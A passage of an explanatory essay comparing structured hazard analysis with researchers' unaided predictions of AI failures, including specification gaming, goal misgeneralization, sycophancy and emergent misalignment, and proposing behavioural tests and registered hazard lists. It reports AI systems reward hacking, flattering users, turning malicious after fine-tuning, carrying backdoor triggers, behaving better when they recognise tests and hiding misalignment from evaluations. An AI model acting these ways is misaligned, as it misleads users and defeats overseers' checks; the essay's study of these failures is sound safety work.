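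The low grades may be somewhat unfair to the methods, because few of these teams analysed training. HILLS omitted the component that learned from rewards, the text-to-image team left out the model itself, and most of the 31 surveyed papers ignored development. A team can't find a fault in a reward that it left off its diagram. None of these teams examined the fine-tuning of a chat model before February 2025, so the methods have had no real trial on emergent misalignment, the one failure that nobody yet knew about.

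For specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, though, the analysts' prior knowledge explains the grades better than the scope of the analysis does. The DeepSTPA team included the design of the reward in its diagram but earned only grade 1. Barrett and colleagues excluded training but earned grade 2 for both failures, because they knew the alignment literature and could fit its ideas into a question about what the staff believe. This comparison is weak because the teams, systems and dates all differ, but the reconstructions support the same conclusion. In the CoinRun reconstruction, whether the analysis earned grade 1 or grade 3 depended on whether the engineer knew about the snow and ruler examples.

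STPA also limits how far the scope can be extended, because an analyst draws the system boundary around the parts that somebody can control. Developers control the training data, the architecture and the reward. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers do not control what the model learns, and sometimes do not understand it, and conclude that this restricts how far an analyst can draw a boundary around the model itself. A wider analysis would therefore have covered more of the causes of specification gaming, most of which lie in the developers' choices, but would have helped less with goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment.

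Companies also have practical reasons for leaving training out. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees thought that FMEA and STPA could usefully structure their work, but the study found substantial obstacles to fitting them into a fast-moving industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers who designed and built the systems. The rest were researchers, advisers and managers. The sample grew partly through personal recommendations, so these proportions may not be typical. If they are, the staff most likely to run a hazard analysis seldom choose the rewards and training data, and would need the engineers who do to take part.

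## What researchers predicted without structured methods

The hazard analyses of real AI systems scored best when someone on the team already knew the alignment literature. The researchers who wrote that literature had no guidewords or worksheets, and reasoned instead from analogies, theories of optimization and odd results that colleagues had reported. The baseline that a structured method has to beat is how early and how precisely they named each failure.

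### Specification gaming

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns to play a war game and then guides policy in a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, he wrote, the machine may well win a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him. He argued by analogy from such fables and from programs that had already learned to play draughts.

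Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the human version of specification gaming in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors concentrate on publishing. Kerr was writing about organizations, but his title also fairly describes giving a machine a bad proxy for the intended goal.

Trained programs also provided examples in the 1990s, including the simulated creatures mentioned earlier. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal and did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The OpenAI boat did much the same thing 18 years later. Andrew Ng and his colleagues published their remedy, the potential-based reward, in 1999.

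In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues generalized from such anecdotes in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their running example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and might therefore disable its own vision. They also proposed safeguards such as trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system to warn them if the system exploits them.

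Six months later, Amodei co-wrote the post about the boat. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained the boat before or after the paper appeared. Either way, the researchers who chose the game's score as a reward assumed that it would reflect finishing the race, even though they had a colleague who could have explained reward hacking in detail.

### Goal misgeneralization

In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which argued from a theory of optimization that a trained network may pursue a different objective from the one its designers used to score it. Training searches for a network that scores well on the training examples. If the network pursues an objective, that objective only has to produce good scores on those examples. The main precedent was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes,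 although people pursue many goals that do nothing for their genes.

One of their invented examples is a cleaning robot trained to remove dust from a room. It might instead learn to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. Both goals lead to the same behavior until the robot notices the soil in a potted plant and vacuums that up too. This is a grade 2 prediction, because the robot keeps its skill and uses it for another specific goal.

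Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed testing the idea with the game of keys and chests described earlier. He expected a program trained where keys were scarce to keep collecting keys it did not need. Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment two years later, alongside CoinRun, and the program did roughly what Barnett expected. His proposal would earn grade 3.

Researchers built the demonstrations to check the theory, so they show that the theory described something possible, but not that anyone forecast a failure in a product. The 2019 paper was mainly about networks that search internally for ways to achieve an objective. The CoinRun agent behaved as the paper predicted, but it may have worked quite differently inside.

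### Sycophancy

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that developers who train models on human approval could not easily tell sycophantic models from honest ones. She compared the developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child cannot easily tell them from honest candidates, because both perform well in the interview.

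The analogy vividly illustrated a familiar proxy problem, in which approval stands in for real usefulness. An example had already appeared in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on human judgements of short video clips. In one task, the hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A few months before Cotra's essay, the Codex team had also warned about code that merely looks good.

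Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured sycophancy in December 2022. They gave models a short biography that revealed a user's opinions, then asked a question related to those opinions. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would favour. But models that had not been trained on human approval did this too, so such training, the predicted mechanism, could not be the only cause. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found better support for that mechanism. In human preference data, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

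### How researchers found emergent misalignment

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. In 2024, Truthful AI, a nonprofit led by Owain Evans, was studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team first trained models on risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. A model trained this way called its own approach "bold", although the examples contained no words like "risk".

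The researchers wanted another habit to test, and Evans suggested insecure code, which they could adapt from an older Anthropic dataset. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40.

Jan Betley mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist and co-author of the later paper, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The alarming answers appeared only when the team moved on to innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored. In the reconstructed hazard analysis of this model, the best-informed guess was that fine-tuning would remove its refusals. The napalm request was in effect a test for that failure, and it did not reveal the problem.

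Evans said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had found the effect "in a way by accident" and that no theory had led them to look for it. He at first suspected that the fine-tuning had broken the model, and the team ran many comparisons to rule this out. Betley, Tan and colleagues call the effect "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*. Their conclusions include the sentence "We should not be surprised by our models in this way".

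According to Evans, nobody had noticed the effect before November 2024, though he does not think it was hard to discover. He suspects researchers could have produced it in the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained when it released ChatGPT in 2022. If he is right, researchers could have found the effect at least two years earlier.

### The survey before publication

Before publishing the emergent misalignment paper, the team surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, who did not know the results. thezvi reproduces Evans's description of the survey in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. Respondents judged how surprising they would find each result in a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

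The design was sensible because the respondents gave their ratings before they knew the outcome, so hindsight could not make it look obvious, and the other entries hid which result the team cared about. Their task was also easier than a real hazard analysis, because they had only to recognize a possible result, not think of it. Their failure therefore suggests a second obstacle for a HAZOP. Even if a HAZOP team had listed "the model praises Hitler", experts would probably have rated it too unlikely to test. The Halden analysts, too, could describe a failure well and still underestimate its probability.

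However, the survey supports only a rough conclusion. Evans later called it "a little survey", and his accounts of it don't include the number of respondents or their ratings. The team also chose the other entries, and if those were dull, any dramatic result would have stood out. Someone who rated the result "highly surprising" could still have given it a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify a test for such a severe outcome.

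In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he was still not really aware of any earlier theoretical model or conceptual argument that implied this kind of generalization. Researchers have not yet settled on an explanation either. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing accounts make different predictions, but each rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

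### Claims that the result was obvious

After publication, some readers said they had expected the result. One commenter quoted by thezvi thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine users in one area would become misaligned more broadly. Evans replied that the surveyed researchers had not expected this, and the commenter answered that he disagreed with those researchers. He might have predicted the result if asked, but he made no such prediction before publication.

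Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. According to thezvi, he predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That is correct, but it would have been equally correct if the model had become obsessed with poetry, so it gets grade 1. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl described to Quanta Magazine an intuition that all current alignment methods are highly superficial. This also gets grade 1, because it implies that safety training may fail but not what behavior will replace it.

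A third commenter admitted he would have expected a general loss of ability along with narrow hacking habits, such as offering to break into a system when asked to analyse its code. These guesses are sensible and similar to those in the reconstructed HAZOP.

Readers also proposed two earlier texts as precursors. One is the 2024 paper on the single direction that controls refusal, which a referee for *Nature* also cited. thezvi thinks the paper is consistent with the result and helps narrow down the cause, but does not imply that a model trained on insecure code will start praising Hitler. The fine-tuned models also had not generally lost their refusals.

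The other candidate is the Waluigi effect, an idea that circulated on the forum LessWrong in 2023. It holds that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, since the model has to represent both. This comes closer because it predicts a broadly malicious character rather than a single bad habit. But if safety training creates that character, the malicious behavior should be absent from a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has had no safety training. In the conference talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that base models show the behavior too, and more strongly than safety-trained models given the same test. The test had to present its questions in the format of the coding tasks because the base models otherwise answered everything with code.

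This test does not rule out a looser version of the idea, in which fine-tuning selects among characters the model already knows from human writing. Slides by Betley and colleagues give this version some support. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the conversation format labelled it as an assistant, but only about 6% of the time when the format labelled it as a second user. However, before February 2025, nobody seems to have predicted from this idea that training on insecure code would be enough to make a model act like a villain.

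### The dated record

The table lists the earliest clear predictions and demonstrations discussed above. An older text may well exist, particularly for specification gaming.

| Failure | First clear written prediction | How the researcher reached it | First clear demonstration in a trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Wiener, 1960 | Analogy with game-playing machines and fables | Simulated creatures and the bicycle program, 1990s |
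| Goal misgeneralization | Hubinger and colleagues, June 2019 | Theory of optimization, with evolution as precedent | Langosco and colleagues, 2021 |
| Sycophancy | Cotra, September 2021 | Approval as a proxy, explained by analogy | Perez and colleagues, December 2022 |
| Emergent misalignment | None known | – | Truthful AI, November 2024, published February 2025 |

Unaided researchers predicted three of the four failures, two of them only a year or two ahead. This record somewhat overstates their foresight, because people remember the warnings that came true. Nobody has counted the failed predictions from the same period, so the record gives some evidence of what share of failures researchers predicted, but not of what share of their predictions came true.

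A researcher could have deduced the three predicted failures from how training works, by asking what the reward measures and which goals would fit the training examples. Nobody could have deduced emergent misalignment from the training procedure, because it depends on the networks themselves associating undisclosed security holes with malicious behavior in general.

### What a structured method could have added

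The table below grades researchers' published ideas on the same scale as the hazard lists. The middle column repeats the likely grades from the reconstructions, and the right-hand column shows the grade for the best idea published before each test case.

| Test case | Competent team with a hazard method | Researchers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | 2 | 1 |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 2, or 3 with an added test | 3 |
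| CoinRun | 1 | 2 |
| Insecure code | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

These grades are judgements, and a difference of one could easily be wrong. Still, the boat is the only case in which the method gets a higher grade than the researchers' predictions. Researchers had described reward hacking in general, but nobody had published a warning that this game's points did not depend on finishing the race. In a HAZOP or STPA, the team would have examined the score, the targets and the course one by one. The method adds a modest kind of completeness by requiring somebody to apply a known idea to every part of a particular design.

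In CoinRun, the guideword "other than" leads a team to move the coin, but the idea that the program will run skilfully past it comes from the theory of learned objectives. A team with both the guideword and the theory could have reached grade 3.

Assigning each hazard an owner would probably have helped most with GPT-4o. By April 2025, Cotra's warning was more than three years old, researchers had published ready-made tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk themselves. But they had not listed it with a named person responsible and blocked the release until that person closed the item. A HAZOP secretary routinely records who is responsible for each item, which an online essay doesn't specify.

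A more recent case suggests that publication alone is still not enough. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure dangerous capabilities. The models had some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed while using them. Evans thinks learning to help with bad activities probably generalized to a somewhat bad disposition. By then, emergent misalignment had been in the literature for more than a year. However, the original experiments could have been falsely reassuring, since the comparison model that obeyed harmful requests had shown little broad misalignment.

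It is harder to claim that structured methods would have predicted these failures earlier than researchers did. A HAZOP of CoinRun in late 2018, about six months before Hubinger and colleagues published their theory, could have recommended moving the coin, and the test would have revealed the failure even if the team had expected something else. For sycophancy, analysts studying the 2017 robot-hand experiment could have asked how approval might rise without accuracy, four years before Cotra's essay. Nobody carried out either analysis, and both examples assume that the analysts would have known which question to ask. A structured method could have revealed emergent misalignment earlier only through routine testing, and a routine test of harmful requests would have missed it, as the napalm question did.

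### Separate questions and direct judgement

One experiment, in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), comes close to comparing structured and unstructured prediction, although it used only language models, not people, as forecasters. The models predicted whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as sycophancy or reward hacking. The failure emerged in about 22% of the 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure in the test set.

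In the unstructured condition, a language model saw 100 training examples, along with descriptions of the target model and the failure, and stated a probability. The structured forecaster used four separate estimates:

- how often this failure had emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure
- how strongly it pushes towards any of the failures on the list
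- how often the target model already misbehaves in this way before fine-tuning

A formula fitted to the earlier runs then combined the four numbers into a probability.

Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts in three ways, two of which matter here. The ranking score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecaster that always answered 22% would get a Brier score of about:

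0.22 × (1 − 0.22)² + 0.78 × (0 − 0.22)² ≈ 0.172

| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model judging directly | 0.653 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four estimates | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four estimates combined by the fitted formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Constant answer of 22% | 0.5 | 0.172 |

Supplying the four estimates accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, but the gain does not come from structure alone, since one of the estimates is a record of past outcomes. Even with the estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were worse than the constant answer. The formula, which had learned from past outcomes, clearly beat the constant answer, and a language model fine-tuned on past outcomes beat it narrowly, with a Brier score of 0.165. These results again show that recognizing a danger is a different ability from judging its likelihood.

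The results are also limited because the failures were measured with multiple-choice questions and the datasets had only 1,000 examples each. OpenAI partly funded the work, and the team that designed the forecaster also built the benchmark.

The choice of estimates matters more than any of this for a comparison with the researchers of 2024. The formula relies almost entirely on an estimate of how strongly the dataset pushes towards failure of any kind. Chen and colleagues included that estimate because research on emergent misalignment had shown that a broad persona drives the effect, whatever the subject of the training data. A team working before that discovery would have had no reason to give the estimate so much weight. It would also have had to write its own list of failures, whereas every forecaster in this experiment was given one.

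## What this implies for finding failures that have not happened yet

A team looking for failures nobody has seen yet has no list to start from, unlike the forecasters in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. How much a hazard method can help that team depends on what is new about the failure.

### Three kinds of new failure

Some failures are new instances of a deviation a team has already listed. If the HAZOP of a racing game includes "more score without more progress", a program that exploits the score of a different game is a new instance of it. Teams can catch these failures fairly reliably if they go through the list again for each new system.

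In other cases, people already know the mechanism from a different kind of system. Instrument engineers knew that a pressure sensor's reading depends on density long before anyone changed the solvent in the tank. Image classifiers had learned to recognize snow instead of wolves before a program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. As in the reconstructions, a guideword helps only if someone on the review team already knows the mechanism.

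Finally, the mechanism may be unknown to everyone, not just the team. Emergent misalignment was unknown until November 2024. After researchers published it, it was a known mechanism that could turn up in new places, such as the Anthropic models trained to answer every request.

A team that has never read alignment research won't know about goal misgeneralization, but adding a colleague who knows the research can solve that problem. In early 2024, no colleague could have helped a team name emergent misalignment, because nobody knew about it yet.

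### Why unknown mechanisms stay off the lists

The case against using hazard methods to find unknown mechanisms is short:

1. HAZOP, FMEA and STPA list departures from a described system.
2. The description contains only variables that the analysts know about.
3. Some failures run through variables that the analysts do not know about.
4. Such failures therefore appear on the list at most as blank entries, which leave out what would go wrong.

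Emergent misalignment strongly suggests that failures can depend on unknown variables. If the persona explanation is right, the key variable is how strongly training activates a malicious character inside the network, which no engineer diagramming a fine-tuning process in early 2024 would have included.

Analysts can include a variable, such as "what the model learns", without understanding it. The reconstructed HAZOP included this one, but its entry, "the model learns something as well as insecure code", doesn't specify what else the model learns, so it is the kind of blank the conclusion describes.

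The claim about departures from a described system is weaker. It fits HAZOP and FMEA well, but STPA analysts list losses and hazards before they diagram the system, so they can include "the model gives users harmful advice" without knowing what would cause it. However, Barrett and colleagues, who chose STPA for their own framework, write that to their knowledge no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every hazard. An STPA team can still act on a blank entry, because it can test for a loss without knowing how it would happen.

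### Testing for losses without knowing the cause

The independent high-level alarm on the tank already works this way. It goes off when the liquid reaches a certain height, whether the sensor has stuck, the valve has jammed or the operator has entered the wrong limit, so the engineer who fits it does not need to have thought of all three.

For a chat model, the equivalent constraint might be "training must not make the model's answers more harmful on any subject". Checking it requires a broad behavioural test after every training change, and a management of change procedure could make that test routine.

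Suppose a company fine-tuned a model in 2024 on 6,000 coding examples without noticing that they contained security holes. For the test, its staff write 1,000 questions about health, money, relationships, politics and the model's own aims, and put some of them in the format of the coding tasks. Both the original and the fine-tuned model answer all 1,000. Another model marks the harmful answers for an employee to read. If each answer costs two cents to produce and mark, the 2,000 answers cost $40. Reading 50 marked answers at two minutes each takes 100 minutes. These figures are invented, but even at ten times the cost, the test would cost much less than 35 hours of meetings for a whole HAZOP team.

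The number of answers the company needs depends on how often the fine-tuned model misbehaves. If it does so with probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Rate of harmful answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cost at two cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | $0.28 |
| 3% | 99 | $1.98 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $60 |
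| 0.001% | About 300,000 | $6,000 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the selected questions and to several percent of the pre-registered ones. A test of 1,000 varied questions would very probably have revealed emergent misalignment before anyone had a theory of it. The entry that led to such a test would get only grade 1 because it includes no mechanism, but it would still have been more useful than the warnings about sycophancy that OpenAI never turned into a test.

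This is a strong reply to the argument above, but it depends on how accurately the second model flags harmful answers. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. It will then flag about 10 of the original model's 1,000 answers. If 3% of the fine-tuned model's answers are harmful, it will flag about 40, which is clearly more. If only 0.1% are harmful, it will flag about 11, and nobody can tell that apart from 10 without reading the flagged answers. Even lower rates can matter. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had received one answer a week, a failure in 0.001% of answers would have affected 5,000 people a week.

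Even a perfect judge would miss some failures. Evans and his co-authors trained some of their models with a backdoor, so that the misalignment showed only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A thousand ordinary questions would almost certainly not include the trigger, so the judge would have no misaligned answers to detect.

The test may also miss a weak effect that further training could strengthen. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a forum post, varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Signs of misalignment appeared in the network's internal activity when only 5% of the data was bad, whereas the best behavioural tests flagged the model only at 50% or more. This is one person's result, and a model with such internal signs may never harm anyone. But a company that checks only a model's answers would not know that its data had begun to change the model.

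A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by simulating real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used this approach to predict how the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour would change after a release. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 categories with large changes, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so for seven, which is about chance. The models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the simulation as in real use. However, 13 categories is a small sample, and somebody had to define each category first.

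That last requirement applies to every test of this kind. The judge marks only what its instructions count as harmful, and a judge looking for dangerous advice in early 2025 might well have passed a flattering answer. Testing for losses therefore still requires foresight, but about what people would mind rather than how a network works, and most teams know much more about what people would mind. They are still likely to overlook losses that build up over months or that single questions cannot reveal, such as the messages OpenAI's models passed to one another through an internal software system.

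Tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. Chen and colleagues warn that developers who repeat safety training after each failure they find may fit the model to the evaluations or teach it to hide its misalignment. The test score then becomes another proxy. A company can slow this by keeping some test questions secret from the people who train the model and replacing them regularly.

### Unknown scenarios on the road

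ISO 21448, a car safety standard published in 2022, has a separate category for unknown dangers. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a motor that delivers power when nobody has asked for it.

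The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary motorway driving | The white lorry, once somebody has found it |
| Unknown | Harmless situations nobody has considered | Whatever the engineers have yet to find |

Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting where it may drive itself. They have to search for the unknown ones, for instance with long drives on public roads, randomly varied simulations and data from cars already sold. Each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom right of the table to the top right. Before release, the company must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

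Making that argument from driving alone requires a great many miles. If no accident occurs in n miles, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per mile. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. Companies therefore also count milder events, such as emergency braking, and rely heavily on simulation. But a simulation varies only what its designers built into it, so it has the same weakness as a hazard list.

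An AI developer could borrow the idea of estimating what is still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate for such cases:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases examined

Suppose testers examine 10,000 simulated conversations and find six kinds of failure that each occur only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.06%. With a million conversations a day, that would be about 600 conversations a day. The estimate assumes that real users behave like the simulated ones and that testers recognize a failure when they see it. But it gives the people approving a release some measure of how incomplete the list of known failures is, which a risk priority number does not.

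### Lists that grow from incidents

The Erlangen radiotherapy department, whose 23 original failure modes covered about two-thirds of the relevant reports, built a system for adding missing failure modes. Staff reported incidents on a web page with a button for each failure mode at their stage of the work and another for new issues. When a report matched no button, a safety officer trained in FMEA worked backwards from the incident to the failure modes that might have contributed to it. Doctors, physicists and other staff then reviewed the proposed entries and their ratings, and each accepted entry became a new button.

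Over 15 months, 42 of the 304 reports described relevant incidents that were not on the list. Kornek and colleagues derived 16 new failure modes from these incidents, which expanded the list from 23 entries to 39.

One of the new entries concerns a deep-learning model that the department used for research. The model could outline unhealthy normal tissue as if it were a tumour. For instance, it had marked a metastasis that doctors had already treated and brought under control. The team rated the failure 8 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 7 for detectability, and noted that somebody should double-check every metastasis the model detects.

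The system also changed how the department handled a known failure. The higher occurrence rating for missing or mislabelled organs raised its risk priority number by a third, and the team then improved its procedures, templates and training. The team never lowered an occurrence rating, because a lack of reports might only mean that staff had stopped reporting. When a page listed too many buttons, staff skipped them and reported a new issue to save time.

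Most of the 16 entries involved ordinary mistakes, so the study is evidence that incidents reveal omissions, but only weak evidence that they reveal unknown mechanisms. The approach also depends on failures first appearing in a mild form. In Erlangen, near misses far outnumbered adverse events, which gave staff many chances to learn before a patient was harmed. A developer can expect similar chances if a failure shows up as strange answers in a test, but not if a model behaves well until it can do serious damage.

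### Experiments on blank entries

A developer can also use a blank entry to plan an experiment instead of waiting for incidents. For the entry "the model learns something as well as insecure code", the developer could fine-tune small models on several kinds of data and ask them all the same wide range of questions. Ten datasets and 20 kinds of behaviour make a table of 200 cells, but filling it takes only ten fine-tuning runs because each model can answer every question. Chen and colleagues built a larger table like this for their forecasts, but its columns were failures that researchers already knew about.

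Finding a new column requires a more open-ended question. A reader could compare answers from the original and fine-tuned models, without knowing which model wrote which, and describe any consistent difference. Truthful AI found emergent misalignment by luck, but a laboratory could make such comparisons on a schedule.

Results of this kind would also help researchers predict failures before training. Another forum post, *Training model to predict its own generalization*, describes training models to answer questions about what further training would do to them. These models predicted emergent misalignment and changes in preferences about trivia better than models without this training did, but the researchers class these as the less surprising cases. They had not validated the method on truly hard cases, partly because they had too few examples that they could reproduce in small models.

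### Hazard analysis with language models

Language models are trained on accounts of far more accidents than any engineer has read about, and they can apply guidewords for half a day without fatigue. Researchers have tried using them for all three hazard methods.

Language models can produce long lists of hazards at little cost. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholder groups, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated one of the hazards, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They present the analysis as an illustration and did not check whether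 any of the hazards occurred.

A list of hazards can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), four language models wrote HAZOP worksheets from the same plant drawing. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they suggested varied little and were mostly procedures for staff.

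*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the car industry. The study collected 3,000 hazard cases that certified engineers had analysed, all involving a car that delivers unrequested drive force, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk. None scored above 0.20 for tracing how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event in the given situation, which is the part an engineer needs for grade 2.

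The models also rated risk badly. The best score for the overall risk class was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly placed 41.0% of the hazardous cases in the lowest class, up from 14.9%. Since every case had the same malfunction, the benchmark does not test whether a model could identify a new one.

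Results for STPA are also mixed. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a braking system and an electricity network, concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to use systems thinking and did not build on their own earlier answers.

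Software around the model can fix part of this. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) creates a slot for each of the four ways every command can be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the researchers had the tool analyse itself, a pair of strong models recovered all eight rules the researchers had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. The lists may therefore improve as models do, but this test measured only whether the models could reproduce rules the researchers already had.

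There is some direct evidence that models can identify failure modes that human analysts overlook. ChatGPT did so in a study by Xu, cited in the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025). One would expect this for mechanisms that are familiar in another field. A model trained on text about the snow and the rulers could have supplied the missing idea in the CoinRun analysis to a team that had never heard of either. It is much less likely to supply a mechanism that nobody had written about, because its knowledge comes from existing literature.

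Using a model may even make the team's own list worse. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from a model's analysis spend most of their time checking it and look less for what it omits. Suppose a team alone would name 60% of the hazards and a model 40%. If they work independently and combine their lists:

1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.40) = 76%

If the team reads the model's list first, and then finds only a quarter of what the model missed:

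0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

The team would have done better without the model. These numbers are invented, and Siddique's argument is theoretical, drawing on research into how people use automation in other jobs. Acting on it takes little effort, however, because the team only has to finish its own list before opening the model's. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, an STPA from 2026, used one language model to propose loss scenarios and another to group them, and it also warns that this can skew which scenarios the analysts consider.

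### Hazard lists registered before training

None of these studies compared a model's list with failures that happened later, and no reconstruction can remove the analyst's knowledge of the outcome. A team could avoid both problems by registering its hazard list before training begins.

The team would write the list from the design documents, state what would count as a match for each entry, and deposit the list with a third party. After training, other researchers who had not seen the list would test the system and record its failures. A separate group would then match failures to entries and grade them. For comparison, a group of equally experienced people would spend the same number of hours on the same documents without guidewords or worksheets. Unlike the analysts in the Halden study, the team would have to think of the failures itself.

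*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) comes close to this design for a different task. It includes a test on 35 research ideas with unpublished experimental results, so the model could not have had access to the results.

A registered test would need many systems. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a recall of 60% from one of 40% takes about 97 failures for each group. If each system produces five failures, each group would have to analyse about 20 systems. Using small models would make this practical, but the test would miss failures that appear only in large ones. The organizers would also have to keep the developers from acting on the lists during the test, because a safeguard that prevented a predicted failure would make a correct prediction look wrong.

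### Models that stop before the discovery

For known failures, researchers could give the old design documents to a language model whose training data end before the failure was discovered. Knowledge of the failure could then not influence the analysis, as it might with a human analyst. Nobody appears to have published a hazard analysis of this kind, although researchers use the same approach to test forecasts of economic and political events.

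The hard part is making sure that the model has no information about the outcome. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that a model's reported cutoff date often differs from its effective one, and mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had information about the president in 1936. Developers also train models further after the main stage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that a suitable cutoff date does not rule out newer information in this later training, and that a model can use such information without mentioning it in its reasoning.

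Comparing a model's performance before and after its cutoff does not reliably reveal leakage either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after their cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern researchers usually take as a sign of leaked answers, because they had more legitimate knowledge about times close to their cutoffs. To measure leakage, researchers need additional evidence, such as results from a comparable model that certainly has not seen the answers.

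Even a little leakage would matter. Zhang and Stadie suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest answer to the true one. The squared error falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value, so the share of the error that disappears is:

1 − (1 − w)² = w × (2 − w)

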